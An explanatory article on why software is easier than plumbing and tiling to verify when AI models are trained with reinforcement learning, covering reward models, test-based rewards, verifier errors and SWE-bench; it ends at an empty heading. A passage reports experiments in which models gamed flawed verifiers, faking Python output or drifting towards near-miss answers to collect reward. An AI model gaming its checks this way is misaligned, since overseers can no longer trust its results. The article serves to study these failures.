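# Why software work is easier to verify than building and trade work when AI is trained on feedback

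## How AI learns from feedback, and how code and building work are checked

Companies that build AI models train them partly on feedback. A model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to produce more work like the attempts that scored well. This takes a great many scores, so it suits work that can be checked quickly and cheaply. Software is the standard example because a computer can run a new piece of code, compare the result with the right one in well under a second, and then do it again. Building and trade work, such as plumbing, tiling and wiring, is harder to score because somebody usually has to go to the site to look at it. Later work often covers it, and the rules it must satisfy differ from one town to the next. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, attributes the digital world's faster progress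 to faster iteration.

### Where the score comes from

A language model is a program that writes text a fragment at a time. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next fragment in an enormous body of existing writing, which makes it fluent but does not particularly favour good answers over bad ones. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes several answers to the same question, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training program makes the high-scoring answers more probable. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes this as the first-stage calculation with each answer weighted by its reward. The verifier, which may be a person, a program or an instrument, determines whether an attempt is good. The task, the tools, the starting state and the verifier together make up the environment in which the model practises. The AI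 researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), wants an environment to allow a reset (a return to the starting state for a fresh attempt), many attempts and an automatic reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward starts from people's preferences. Annotators read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Collecting enough of these choices takes time and money, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and let it score the answers nobody has time to read. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B and puts the probability that a person prefers A at

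1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, about 88% of people should prefer A. Only the gap counts, so a score has no meaning by itself. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reward of −14.5, which makes sense only beside the scores of other answers to the same question.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the choices behind these scores as "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous", and the reward model learns whatever the annotators happened to like. For example, Wang and colleagues note that long answers and answers that match the user's beliefs can earn high rewards without being any better. A false pass is bad work that the verifier accepts.

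Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known correct one and 0 if it does not. For code, the program is usually a set of tests. The reward is easy to interpret, and RLVR has become the normal method for mathematics and programming. Its typical error is a false fail, in which the verifier rejects good work. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a checker whose stored answer is "3 hours" may reject "180 minutes". RLVR also works only for tasks for which somebody can write a checker, so developers of recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, have used both RLVR and reward models.

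A lot of professional work falls in between. An expert can tell good from bad, no program can, and a bare preference throws away the expert's reasons. Expert evaluation of this kind usually relies on a rubric, a written list of criteria with points, which AI researchers borrowed from educational marking. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, ask that the criteria be explicit, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent checking. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such a list into a reward by dividing the weight of the criteria that an answer meets by the total weight:

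r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a householder asks how to waterproof a shower floor, and a tiler writes three criteria: the answer recommends a leak test before tiling (weight 1.0), says to slope the floor towards the drain (0.7) and warns about drying times (0.3). An answer that omits the slope but meets the other two criteria scores (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65. RLVR is the special case where the rubric has only one criterion.

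An expert cannot mark every answer in a training run, so Gunjal and colleagues had a language model apply the rubrics to 16 answers per question. Language models also wrote most of the rubrics. On 1,000 health conversations, a model trained this way scored 35.9% when the rubric writer could see a reference answer and 32.0% when it could not. Training with human-written rubrics gave 34.8%, and training with a judge that marked out of ten without a rubric gave 23.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a rubric at all, and the reference answer, a stand-in for the expert, added about four points. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that the method depends strongly on the quality of the verifier.

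### A date bug

A subscription service might calculate each customer's renewal date by adding a year to the start date, using code that fails for anyone who joined on 29 February. To fix it, a programmer copies the repository, the shared store of the code and its history, and reproduces the fault in the copy. Any colleague with access can do the same and read every line. A repository is an example of an inspectable artefact, meaning a finished piece of work that a checker can open, copy and examine in full. If the first repair makes matters worse, the programmer deletes the copy and has lost only a few minutes.

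The change comes with a unit test, a short program that runs one small piece of the code and compares the result with the expected one. Here the test might supply a start date of 29 February 2024 and expect a renewal on 28 February 2025. Google's software engineering handbook suggests that about 80% of tests be of this type, because they run fast and give the same result every time. An engineer there may well run thousands of them in a day. Speed matters for people as well as models. DORA's *Test automation*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, warns that long feedback cycles make it harder for developers to learn to build good code.

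A test can pass when the program is broken or fail when it works. One of Google's examples is a test that checks whether the program sent the database a command to save a new user. If a bug deletes the record a moment later, the test still passes. If a programmer swaps the save command for an equivalent one, the test fails although nothing has broken. The date test has a simpler weakness, because somebody had to choose 28 February over 1 March. If the company promised its customers 1 March, the test passes and the customers get the wrong date.

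Code review is the step most likely to catch that. Google requires it for nearly every change. The author uploads the change, the review tool shows which lines differ, colleagues comment, the author revises, and another engineer marks the result "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the code and someone with proven command of the programming language must also approve the change, but one reviewer often fills all three roles.

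Code review takes up much of skilled people's time. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on it. AI has added to this work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized firm where about 90% of changes were labelled as AI-authored by the spring of 2026. The work per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Programmers withdrew changes no more often than before, which is mildly reassuring, but they withdraw a change only when somebody has noticed a fault. When Newman and colleagues asked developers how reviewing had changed, 71% reported a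 shift towards concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem.

Then the team releases the fix. If it doesn't work properly, they can restore the previous version, but they cannot recall the renewal notices sent in the meantime.

### A shower

In the building example, a plumber and a tiler refit a shower, moving some pipes and replacing the old tray with a tiled floor. Rules for this work vary by place, and the ones below come from several parts of the United States.

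The job begins with the building authority, the public body or official who decides whether local work meets the rules. The code published by the Minnesota Legislature requires a permit to alter the pipework, but tiling alone needs no building permit. The authority may waive the plumbing permit for something as small as a new sink tap. So the official has much more control over the plumber's part of the shower than over the tiler's.

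At the stage tradespeople call the rough-in, the plumber opens the wall and runs the new pipes. This is the only time the pipework is in full view, so an inspector has to see it before anyone covers it or fits the fixtures. The Minnesota Legislature forbids work beyond each inspection point until the official approves. The pipes also undergo a pressure test. In North Carolina, according to the NC Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Rough Plumbing and Shower Pan Installation* (2019), the plumber fills the drains of a one- or two-family house with water to at least three feet above the highest drainage fitting, so that its weight exposes bad joints. Fixing a leak at this point takes a fitting and some time. The inspection visit is the larger burden. The Metropolitan Airports Commission's *Field Inspection Procedure*, from Minneapolis, allows the official to require a working day's notice, and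 the City of Fayetteville's *Plumbing Inspections* lists unready work and locked doors among the common mistakes.

The next step is the waterproofing, a liner or coating under the tiles that keeps water out of the rest of the house. In Minnesota, the City of Hastings' *All-Inclusive Bathroom Finish* includes a flood test for tiled showers built on site. In California, the City of Mountain View's *Tub and Shower Replacement Permit Requirements* includes a similar one. North Carolina's test is to plug the drain, fill the floor to a depth of at least two inches, wait at least fifteen minutes and look for leaks. In Florida, Pinellas County's *Offline Report Inspection Instructions* (2026) let a contractor submit phone pictures instead of having an inspector visit, provided they show a level on the slope in every direction, all the corners and seams, and the pan first full and then drained without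 puddles.

The shower liner test is the closest bathroom equivalent to a unit test, a simple check with a yes-or-no result. But it covers only the liner in place on the day of the test. The NC Office of the State Fire Marshal wrote its ruling in reply to an installer who said, "We typically install a shower pan liner to pass plumbing inspection". The installer then removed that liner before building the shower, so the inspector had approved a liner that wouldn't be in the finished shower. The office responded by allowing a separate test once the installer is ready to build. Software has no exact counterpart to this problem as long as the team releases the version it tested, because a copy of code is identical to the original.

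Where no local rule requires a flood test, the installer decides whether to do one. The Tile Council of North America recommends the test but doesn't require it, according to the tile installer's blog DIY Tile Guy, and some installers hesitate to leave 60 gallons of water overnight above a finished kitchen.

Then the tiler lays the tiles, and the liner becomes concealed work, which means building work that later work covers. The householder sees only tile and grout, and anyone who wants to examine the liner has to break the floor, and probably the liner too. If a plumber covers pipes before approval, the Minnesota Legislature lets the authority order them uncovered, and the authority does not pay for the damage. *Types of Inspections*, from Fayette County, Georgia, gives an engineer's signed evaluation as the alternative to opening up the work.

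At the final inspection, Pinellas County requires the shower floor to be flooded and then fully drained. This test will expose a badly sloped floor but is unlikely to reveal a pinhole in the liner. Under Minnesota law, passing an inspection does not excuse a violation, and the permit holder remains responsible. Jaspector, a trade site, describes how a bad corner fold or a small puncture can keep the mortar wet and rot the floor beneath, with mould or a smell appearing months after the job. A leap-year bug can stay hidden even longer, but a programmer can test the code with any date immediately, while a builder can't reproduce three years of shower use in an afternoon.

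### What an AI might produce for the trades

An AI model could help with that bathroom by giving written advice, producing drawings and calculations, or doing the physical work through a robot. A plumber can grade written advice against a rubric from anywhere, and can grade dozens of answers in one sitting. But the grade covers only the text, because whether the advice suits this bathroom depends on the joists under it and the local building rules, which the plumber doesn't know unless the question includes them.

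Drawings and calculations are easier to check automatically than physical building work. Building officials already examine them before any work starts, and many of the rules set measurements. The City of Hastings requires a shower interior of at least 1,024 square inches (equal to a 32-inch square), room in it for a 30-inch circle, and at least 15 inches between the centre of a toilet and the side wall. A program can read such distances off a digital model of the building. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models wrote scripts to check building models against five rules. For rules of this type, a drawing can earn a reward much as code does, but the reward would not depend on whether the finished shower leaked.

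A robot that laid the liner itself would face the same conditions as a plumber or tiler. The verifier has to be on site or look through a camera, every attempt uses up material, and starting over means stripping the floor. The flood test could supply the reward, but each test takes fifteen minutes of standing water. Gunjal and colleagues scored 16 attempts at a single question. Flood-testing that many attempts in one shower would take four hours, not counting the time to build and tear out the floor each time.

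## What makes a task cheap to check in theory

Wei argues that how easily AI can learn a task depends largely on how much effort checking takes compared with doing. For example, a sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

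### Wei's and Karpathy's conditions

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the results are to check. Wei lists five conditions that make checking easy: people agree on which solutions are good, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's result closely tracks the quality of the work (low noise), and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them (a graded reward).

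The evidence for the law is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and AI has so far solved most of those benchmarks. But Wei also notes that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would have been unlikely to become popular. The evidence therefore comes mostly from tasks that were easy to check, and we can infer little from it about how fast AI would have improved at tasks that are hard to check. "Proportional" is also imprecise, since there is no unit for measuring verifiability.

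Willison quotes Karpathy's three conditions (resettable, efficient and rewardable), which describe whether an AI can practise a task. In a later remark, also quoted by Willison, Karpathy contrasts OpenAI's free voice assistant, which fumbles simple questions, with its paid coding model, which can spend an hour restructuring a whole code base. He gives verifiable rewards as only one of two reasons for the progress in coding.

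Wei's conditions are about the check, while two of Karpathy's are about the attempt. This distinction matters a great deal for a shower but hardly at all for code, where an attempt is only more text. Here are rough grades for the date bug and the shower refit on all eight conditions.

| Condition | Date bug | Shower refit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth (Wei) | Good, once somebody has chosen between 28 February and 1 March | Fair: everyone wants a dry floor, but people disagree about neat tiling |
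| Speed (Wei) | Good: under a second | Poor: fifteen minutes of standing water, plus the visit |
| Scale (Wei) | Good: a separate copy for every attempt | Poor: every extra check needs another shower and another visit |
| Low noise (Wei) | Fair: the test covers only the dates somebody thought of | Fair: the flood test finds leaks on the day, in the liner then in place |
| Graded reward (Wei) | Fair: the share of tests passed | Fair: the fall in water level, although the rule is pass or fail |
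| Resettable (Karpathy) | Good: delete the copy | Poor: strip the floor |
| Efficient (Karpathy) | Good: thousands of attempts a day | Poor: days of labour for each attempt |
| Rewardable (Karpathy) | Good: a program sets the score | Fair: a sensor could read the water level, but somebody has to plug the drain |

The shower and the bug are about equal on noise and graded reward. The shower is worse on speed, scale, resetting and efficiency, which are all matters of time and money.

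The graded reward deserves more attention than its place at the end of Wei's list suggests. The software blogger Alperen Keles gives the example of prime factorisation, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, yet Keles doubts that practice would make a model good at it, because a wrong answer gives no information about how wrong it is. Keles therefore proposes "verifiable progress" as the real limit. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) give this some mathematical support in *Rate or Fate?*. They work out that if a model never produces a correct solution to a problem, pass-or-fail rewards cannot teach it one, since there is no success to make more probable. For pass-or-fail tasks, Wei suggests averaging the results over many examples. That gives a graded score for the model as a whole, but it doesn't help with a problem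 on which every attempt fails. A flood test scored as pass or fail has the same weakness, because a floor with one bad corner and a floor with no liner both get zero.

### The cost of many attempts

Some checks are expensive to prepare and cheap to repeat. Wei's example is LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, where somebody writes the test cases once and the site can then check any solution quickly. If F is the cost of preparing a check, c the cost of each use and n the number of attempts, the total is

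F + n·c.

Physical work adds b, the cost of building each attempt and clearing it away again:

F + n·(b + c).

To illustrate the formula, suppose that preparation costs $1,000 in both cases, running a software test costs 5 cents, an inspection costs $300 and building a shower floor costs $2,000. For 10,000 attempts, the total is $1,000 + $500 = $1,500 for software and about $23 million for building.

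The cost gap depends heavily on the number of attempts. Ten attempts cost about $1,000 in software and $24,000 in building, a ratio of 24 to one. For 10,000 attempts the ratio is more than 15,000 to one, because the software developer spreads the cost of preparation over all of them while the builder pays in full every time. A plumbing firm can afford to compare ten ways of folding a liner, but at the builder's $2,400 per attempt, a training run that needs thousands of attempts would cost millions of dollars.

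Building accounts for $20 million of the $23 million, so even free inspections would save only 13%, and phone pictures or site cameras alone cannot reduce the total much. A developer could avoid most of b by practising in a simulation, or by learning from showers that customers are already paying for. But a simulation is only as good as its model of water and mortar. A householder who lends a bathroom is left with whatever the attempt produces, and nobody would let a robot try sixteen times on the same floor.

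The software figures understate the cost, though, because a set of tests normally fits only one task. If a model makes 16 attempts at each task, 10,000 attempts cover 625 tasks, and at $100 of preparation per task F rises to $62,500. If a programmer also reads every attempt, at $25 each, that adds $250,000. The total is still only about a seventieth of the building bill, but most of it now pays for a programmer's time, and the cost of reading each attempt does not fall as the number of attempts grows.

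### When the verifier is wrong

Suppose a verifier passes good work with probability t and bad work with probability f. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average reward is t for good work and f for bad work. The difference, t − f, is known in statistics as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that decides by coin toss.

Rad and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the direction of training depends on the sign of this gap. In their model, bad answers gradually disappear when the gap is positive. The system being trained drifts when the gap is zero and gets worse when it is negative. They then trained a small language model to write Python, adding random errors to the rewards, and the direction of learning changed at zero as predicted.

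The size of the gap determines how much checking it takes to tell good work from bad. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of checks, so halving the error takes four times as many. The number of checks needed therefore grows roughly as

1 / (t − f)².

An accurate verifier might have t = 0.95 and f = 0.10, and a lax one t = 0.80 and f = 0.50. The gaps, t − f, are 0.85 and 0.30, and (0.85 / 0.30)² is about 8, so the lax verifier needs about eight times as many checks. This is an underestimate, because the lax verifier's results also vary more from one attempt to the next. Training time may increase less. In Rad and colleagues' model, which assumes enough attempts at each step for chance to cancel out, training time grows only about as 1/(t − f), and with these figures the lax verifier would make training take roughly three to five times as long.

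The lax verifier is much worse than that for somebody who has to rely on a single result, such as a householder, because only a training program can average over thousands of them. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts are good. The accurate verifier passes 19 good attempts and 8 bad ones, so 70% of the work it passes is good. The lax verifier passes 16 good attempts and 40 bad ones, so only 29% is good.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports values like these for two checkers on a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a gap of about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a gap of about 0.50. By the square rule, the language model would need about three times as many checks as the rule-based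 checker.

Training can tolerate random errors surprisingly well. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports runs with 25 combinations of false-pass and false-fail rates in rewards from unit tests. The best average test score was 0.892 with both rates at 5% and 0.869 with both at 30%, although the square rule implies that the 30% case needs about five times as many checks. With both rates at 50%, the best score was still 0.781. At that rate the verifier's results are random and carry no information about which answers are correct, so the model could probably do most of these tasks before training, and noise could do little harm. The runs shared one random seed, so small differences between them may be luck.

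### Errors that a model can learn

Averaging repeated tests works when the errors are unrelated to how the work was done. If an inspector misreads the water level at random in one flood test out of ten, installers can't exploit the mistakes by changing how they lay the liner. Good liners still pass more often than bad ones, and the difference shows over enough tests. But if the inspector always passes a floor with fresh sealant along its visible edge, an installer can get a bad floor passed every time by smearing sealant there, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

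Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this difference with decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can always work out the right answer to such a sum, so they could plant errors in the verifier and measure the effect of each. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed final performance. They then made the verifier accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an error-free verifier, because the model had learned to replace the arithmetic with something that looked like a Python program and to invent its output. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of sound arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

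In another run, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. After about 50 training steps, it accepted nearly every wrong answer, because the model had shifted towards producing these near misses. Almost all attempts then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. In the noise model, f is a fixed property of the verifier, but in this run it rose almost to 1 as the model changed. A low f measured before training would not have predicted this.

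Consistent false fails do less damage because a model that loses reward for a particular format can stop using it. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

A false pass can do this kind of harm only if the model can find it. According to Gupta and Joshi, a trigger word that worked only half the time was not exploited. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which studied the kind of weak test suites developers really use, found that false passes persisted during training but did not increase. Close to half of the reward from these false passes went to code with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. That seems right for the cases they cover, but of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from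 the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Nobody knows how readily a robot would discover the sealant trick.

### Which numbers would change the answer

If a check's errors are random, the cost of a given amount of information, leaving preparation aside, is proportional to (b + c) / (t − f)². A flood test that never errs has a gap, t − f, of 1. At the assumed costs of $2,300 for a floor and its inspection and 5 cents for a software test, the software test would cost as much as the flood test for the same information only if its gap were about 0.005, which is barely better than chance. If a programmer also reads every attempt, at $25 each, the break-even gap rises to about 0.10. With costs this far apart, a cheap software test can be much less accurate than the flood test and still give more information per dollar.

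This argument fails when a check makes the same error every time. A temporary shower liner can pass 10,000 flood tests, and the shower can still leak if the installer fits a different liner afterwards. Similarly, rerunning the date test will never reveal that the company promised its customers 1 March.

The inputs to these formulas also have to be measured. We can't tell whether a plumbing inspection or a typical test suite is the more reliable check without measuring t and f, and the flood test might well be more reliable. We also need to measure c to know how much of the software advantage remains once people have to read the code. Because a model can learn to produce false passes, we have to measure f on the trained model's work as well as on the samples available at the start.

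### Waiting for the leak

Slow feedback limits training in a way that more money does not easily fix. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has to wait for the scores from the one before. If testing a batch of code takes ten minutes, there is time for 144 rounds a day. If it takes six months to see whether a batch of showers leaks, there is time for two rounds a year. Building 10,000 showers side by side makes each round more informative but does not increase the number of rounds.

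The developer could instead use the same-day flood test, which gives a faster but less accurate reward. If "good" means a floor that is still dry after three years, then f includes every floor that passes today and leaks within the three years. Whether the faster reward is the better choice depends on how many floors fail late.

A late result is also hard to trace to its cause. The AI researcher John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), describes a product that works only if all 100 people who built it did their parts correctly. If it fails, the worker who made one connector cannot tell whether the connector was to blame. Similarly, if the ceiling under a three-year-old shower is damp, the water may come from a pipe joint, the liner or a screw that somebody later drove through the wall.

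Some results in software also arrive late. A programmer in the online discussion *this is not a good characterization of Paul's views* can review a colleague's finished code much faster than write it, but needs a few months of watching users to tell whether the feature was worth building. A test can simulate a leap year to check for the date bug now, but it can't show in advance whether a customer will cancel.

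### Whether checking is easier than doing

Wei's law assumes that many useful tasks are easier to check than to do. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have long disagreed about whether this is true in general. The question matters to them because people may want to hand alignment research itself to AI systems, and would then have to judge the results.

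Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it halts. Wentworth thinks people believe checking is easier because they have NP in mind, a class of problems whose solutions are, by definition, quick to check.

The halting example is weaker than it looks because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, someone who claims that a program halts can also state how many steps it takes, and a checker can then run it for that many steps to confirm the claim. The difficulty of checking therefore depends partly on what the producer hands over with the work. A tiler can similarly photograph the liner from every side before covering it, although a photograph proves less than a step count.

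Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose views Wentworth was disputing, replied with the example of a pile of sand that has to be more than six inches tall. It is very hard to check a pile that exceeds six inches by a millionth of an inch, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a verifier used in training can reject anything doubtful. It will then reject some good work, but the gap between t and f can still widen. For example, if strictness lowers t from 0.80 to 0.60 and f from 0.50 to 0.05, the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.55.

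The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes a related case in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large code base, but if a second model points to a suspected bug, a person can judge much more easily whether it is real. Wentworth's side can fairly reply that it is still hard to confirm that no other bugs remain. Similarly, a householder can see a damp patch once somebody points to it, but a dry ceiling doesn't prove that the liner is sound.

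Wentworth also argues that a refrigerator, keyboard or water bottle, if researched deeply, will usually turn out to have flaws that the buyer never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Critics replied that this attacks a different claim, since checking a refrigerator thoroughly may be hard and still be much easier than designing a better one. In the discussion of Christiano's views, Wentworth answered that one property is enough to cause trouble if it is both essential and hard to check. In the shower example, an inspector can measure the width, slope and drain position in minutes, but those measurements don't help if there is a pinhole in a corner fold.

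The two sides are partly answering different questions. To train a model, a verifier only needs to pass good work more often than bad, and Christiano's weaker claim is enough for that. When a single finished job must not fail, someone has to check every essential property before accepting it, and here Wentworth's argument is stronger. His worry is more pressing in training than in ordinary delegation, because training rewards whatever gets past the verifier, as the "python" experiment showed.

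### The air-conditioner test

In 2022 Wentworth and Christiano applied the dispute to a real product, a top-rated portable air conditioner with a single hose, which Wentworth had complained about. The machine blows hot air out of the window through the hose, which draws warm outdoor air into the home through other gaps. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and give it five stars. Wentworth thought that a second hose, costing about $20, would make a large difference. Christiano expected a modest one, citing the official efficiency ratings and a comparison by the product-review site Wirecutter. But Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine, and 80% of the weight in the ratings went to conditions in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the indoor air.

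Wentworth's *Preregistration* set out the test and the predictions in advance. Wentworth would attach a cardboard second hose, wait for a bedroom's temperature to settle, and compare the indoor-outdoor temperature difference with one hose and with two. Wentworth was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase the difference by at least half, and thought it would most likely double. Christiano predicted an increase of 33% to 43%.

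*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that on the high fan setting, the room was 18.7°F cooler than outdoors with one hose and 22.2°F cooler with two, an increase of 19%. On the low setting, the increase was 10%. But the room was already 13.1°F cooler than outdoors with the machine switched off, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool, so most of the measured temperature difference didn't come from the air conditioner.

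Wentworth then compared the room's temperature with its temperature when the machine was off. One hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, roughly the predicted doubling. This comparison ignores changes in the weather during the day. Subtracting 13.1°F from each of the original differences instead gives 5.6°F for one hose and 9.1°F for two, an increase of about 63%. The same afternoon's data supports an improvement of 19%, 63% or nearly 100%, depending on the baseline. Wentworth acknowledges choosing the most favourable baseline after seeing the results and warns readers to be suspicious of that choice. Commenters also objected that a single hose had brought the room below 70°F, which is as cool as most people want it, so the two sides did not agree on what a good air conditioner has to do.

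Christiano's prediction had come from a formula for the share of cooling that a single hose wastes:

(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature).

Christiano had guessed that the exhaust air was about 130°F. Wentworth measured 98 to 100°F. With the measured temperatures, the same formula predicts that a second hose would increase the cooling by 75% to 180%.

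## Training experiments that use software tests as rewards

In the air-conditioner test, the result depended on which starting temperature the comparison used. With code, the starting point is a set of files that anyone can restore exactly. Developers of coding models use this to turn old bug reports into training tasks.

### From a bug report to an environment

Suppose a programmer fixed the date bug in a public project two years ago. A developer can turn that fix into an environment as follows.

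1. Find the pull request, which is the proposed change in which the programmer submitted the fix and a new test for 29 February.
2. Restore the repository to its state just before the fix, and remove the later history, where a model could look up the answer.
3. Package the old code in a container, a sealed bundle that also holds the versions of the programming language and libraries that the code needs.
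4. Hide the new test. Run it on the old code, where it should fail, and on the code with the programmer's fix, where it should pass. If either result is wrong, drop the task.
5. Start a fresh copy of the container, give the model the bug report, and let it read files, edit them and run programs.
6. Put the hidden test back and run it along with the project's older tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
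7. Delete the copy.

The pattern comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which used it to measure models rather than to train them. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Only 11,407 were accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and touched the tests, and 2,294 of those passed the trial run in step 4. The average bug report is 195 words long, the average code base has 438,000 lines, and the programmer's fix changes about 33 of them. A typical task also reruns 51 tests of features that already worked, so a repair that breaks one of those features fails. The researchers dropped tasks whose tests called a function that the fix had introduced, because nobody could guess its name. They set up the software by hand, once for each release of each project, since containers and automation came only later.

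In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. Most later studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked, because tests taken from real projects are often too specific or unrelated to the issue, as *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) points out. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba solved 75.3% of that subset. Alibaba's researchers had built 807,693 training environments from pull requests.

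### Eight attempts at one bug

Many of these projects use group-relative training, which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model tries to fix the date bug eight times and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The training program makes the text of the two passing attempts somewhat more probable and the text of the six failing ones less so. A cap limits how much one update can change the model.

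| Attempts that pass, out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A passing attempt changes the model more when fewer attempts in its group pass. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

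Tasks therefore have to be hard but not too hard. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, only about 15% of groups of eight attempts will contain a pass, compared with about 73% of groups of 64. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a set of coding environments whose developers kept only tasks with at least one success and one failure.

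The formula also gives a fair comparison only if all the attempts in a group start from the same state. Suppose eight tilers each work in a different bathroom, and the two with the flattest subfloors pass the flood test. The formula would give their methods +1.73, even though they passed partly because of their floors. Avoiding this would require eight identical bathrooms, whereas a programmer can easily make eight identical copies of a repository.

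### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the usual starting point for this kind of training. DeepSeek took a base model that had only learned to predict text and trained it with RLVR on mathematics, code and other checkable problems, without human-written demonstrations. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it cost $202,000, or about four cents an attempt. That covers writing the answers, scoring them and updating the model, but not the base model. Further stages produced the released model, R1, and brought the total to $294,000.

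DeepSeek's R1 improved on its earlier model, V3, much more in contest programming than in software engineering. On Codeforces, a contest site, V3 had a rating of 1134, better than about 59% of human competitors, and R1 reached 2029, better than 96%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek explains that it had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering tasks because evaluation took so long. The training data included 17,000 contest questions and 8,000 bug fixes.

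This supports the idea that checking speed matters, because contest problems and repository work are both code and DeepSeek trained the same model on both. But it isn't a controlled comparison. A contest rating and a percentage of solved bugs are different scales, R1 also learned from about 800,000 worked examples, and DeepSeek had less training data for repository work. It does show that contest code can be tested in seconds, while code in a large repository often can't.

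*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes automatically generating unit tests for a broad range of coding tasks and using them as rewards. The average number of turns the model took on a task grew from 50 to 130 during reinforcement learning. Patel and AJ (2025) note in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that longer attempts slow down every round of training.

DeepSeek also tried a reward model that predicted which answers users would find helpful. As training with this model continued, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The preferences came from another language model rather than people, so this is evidence about automated judges more than about human ones.

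### Tests compared with model judges

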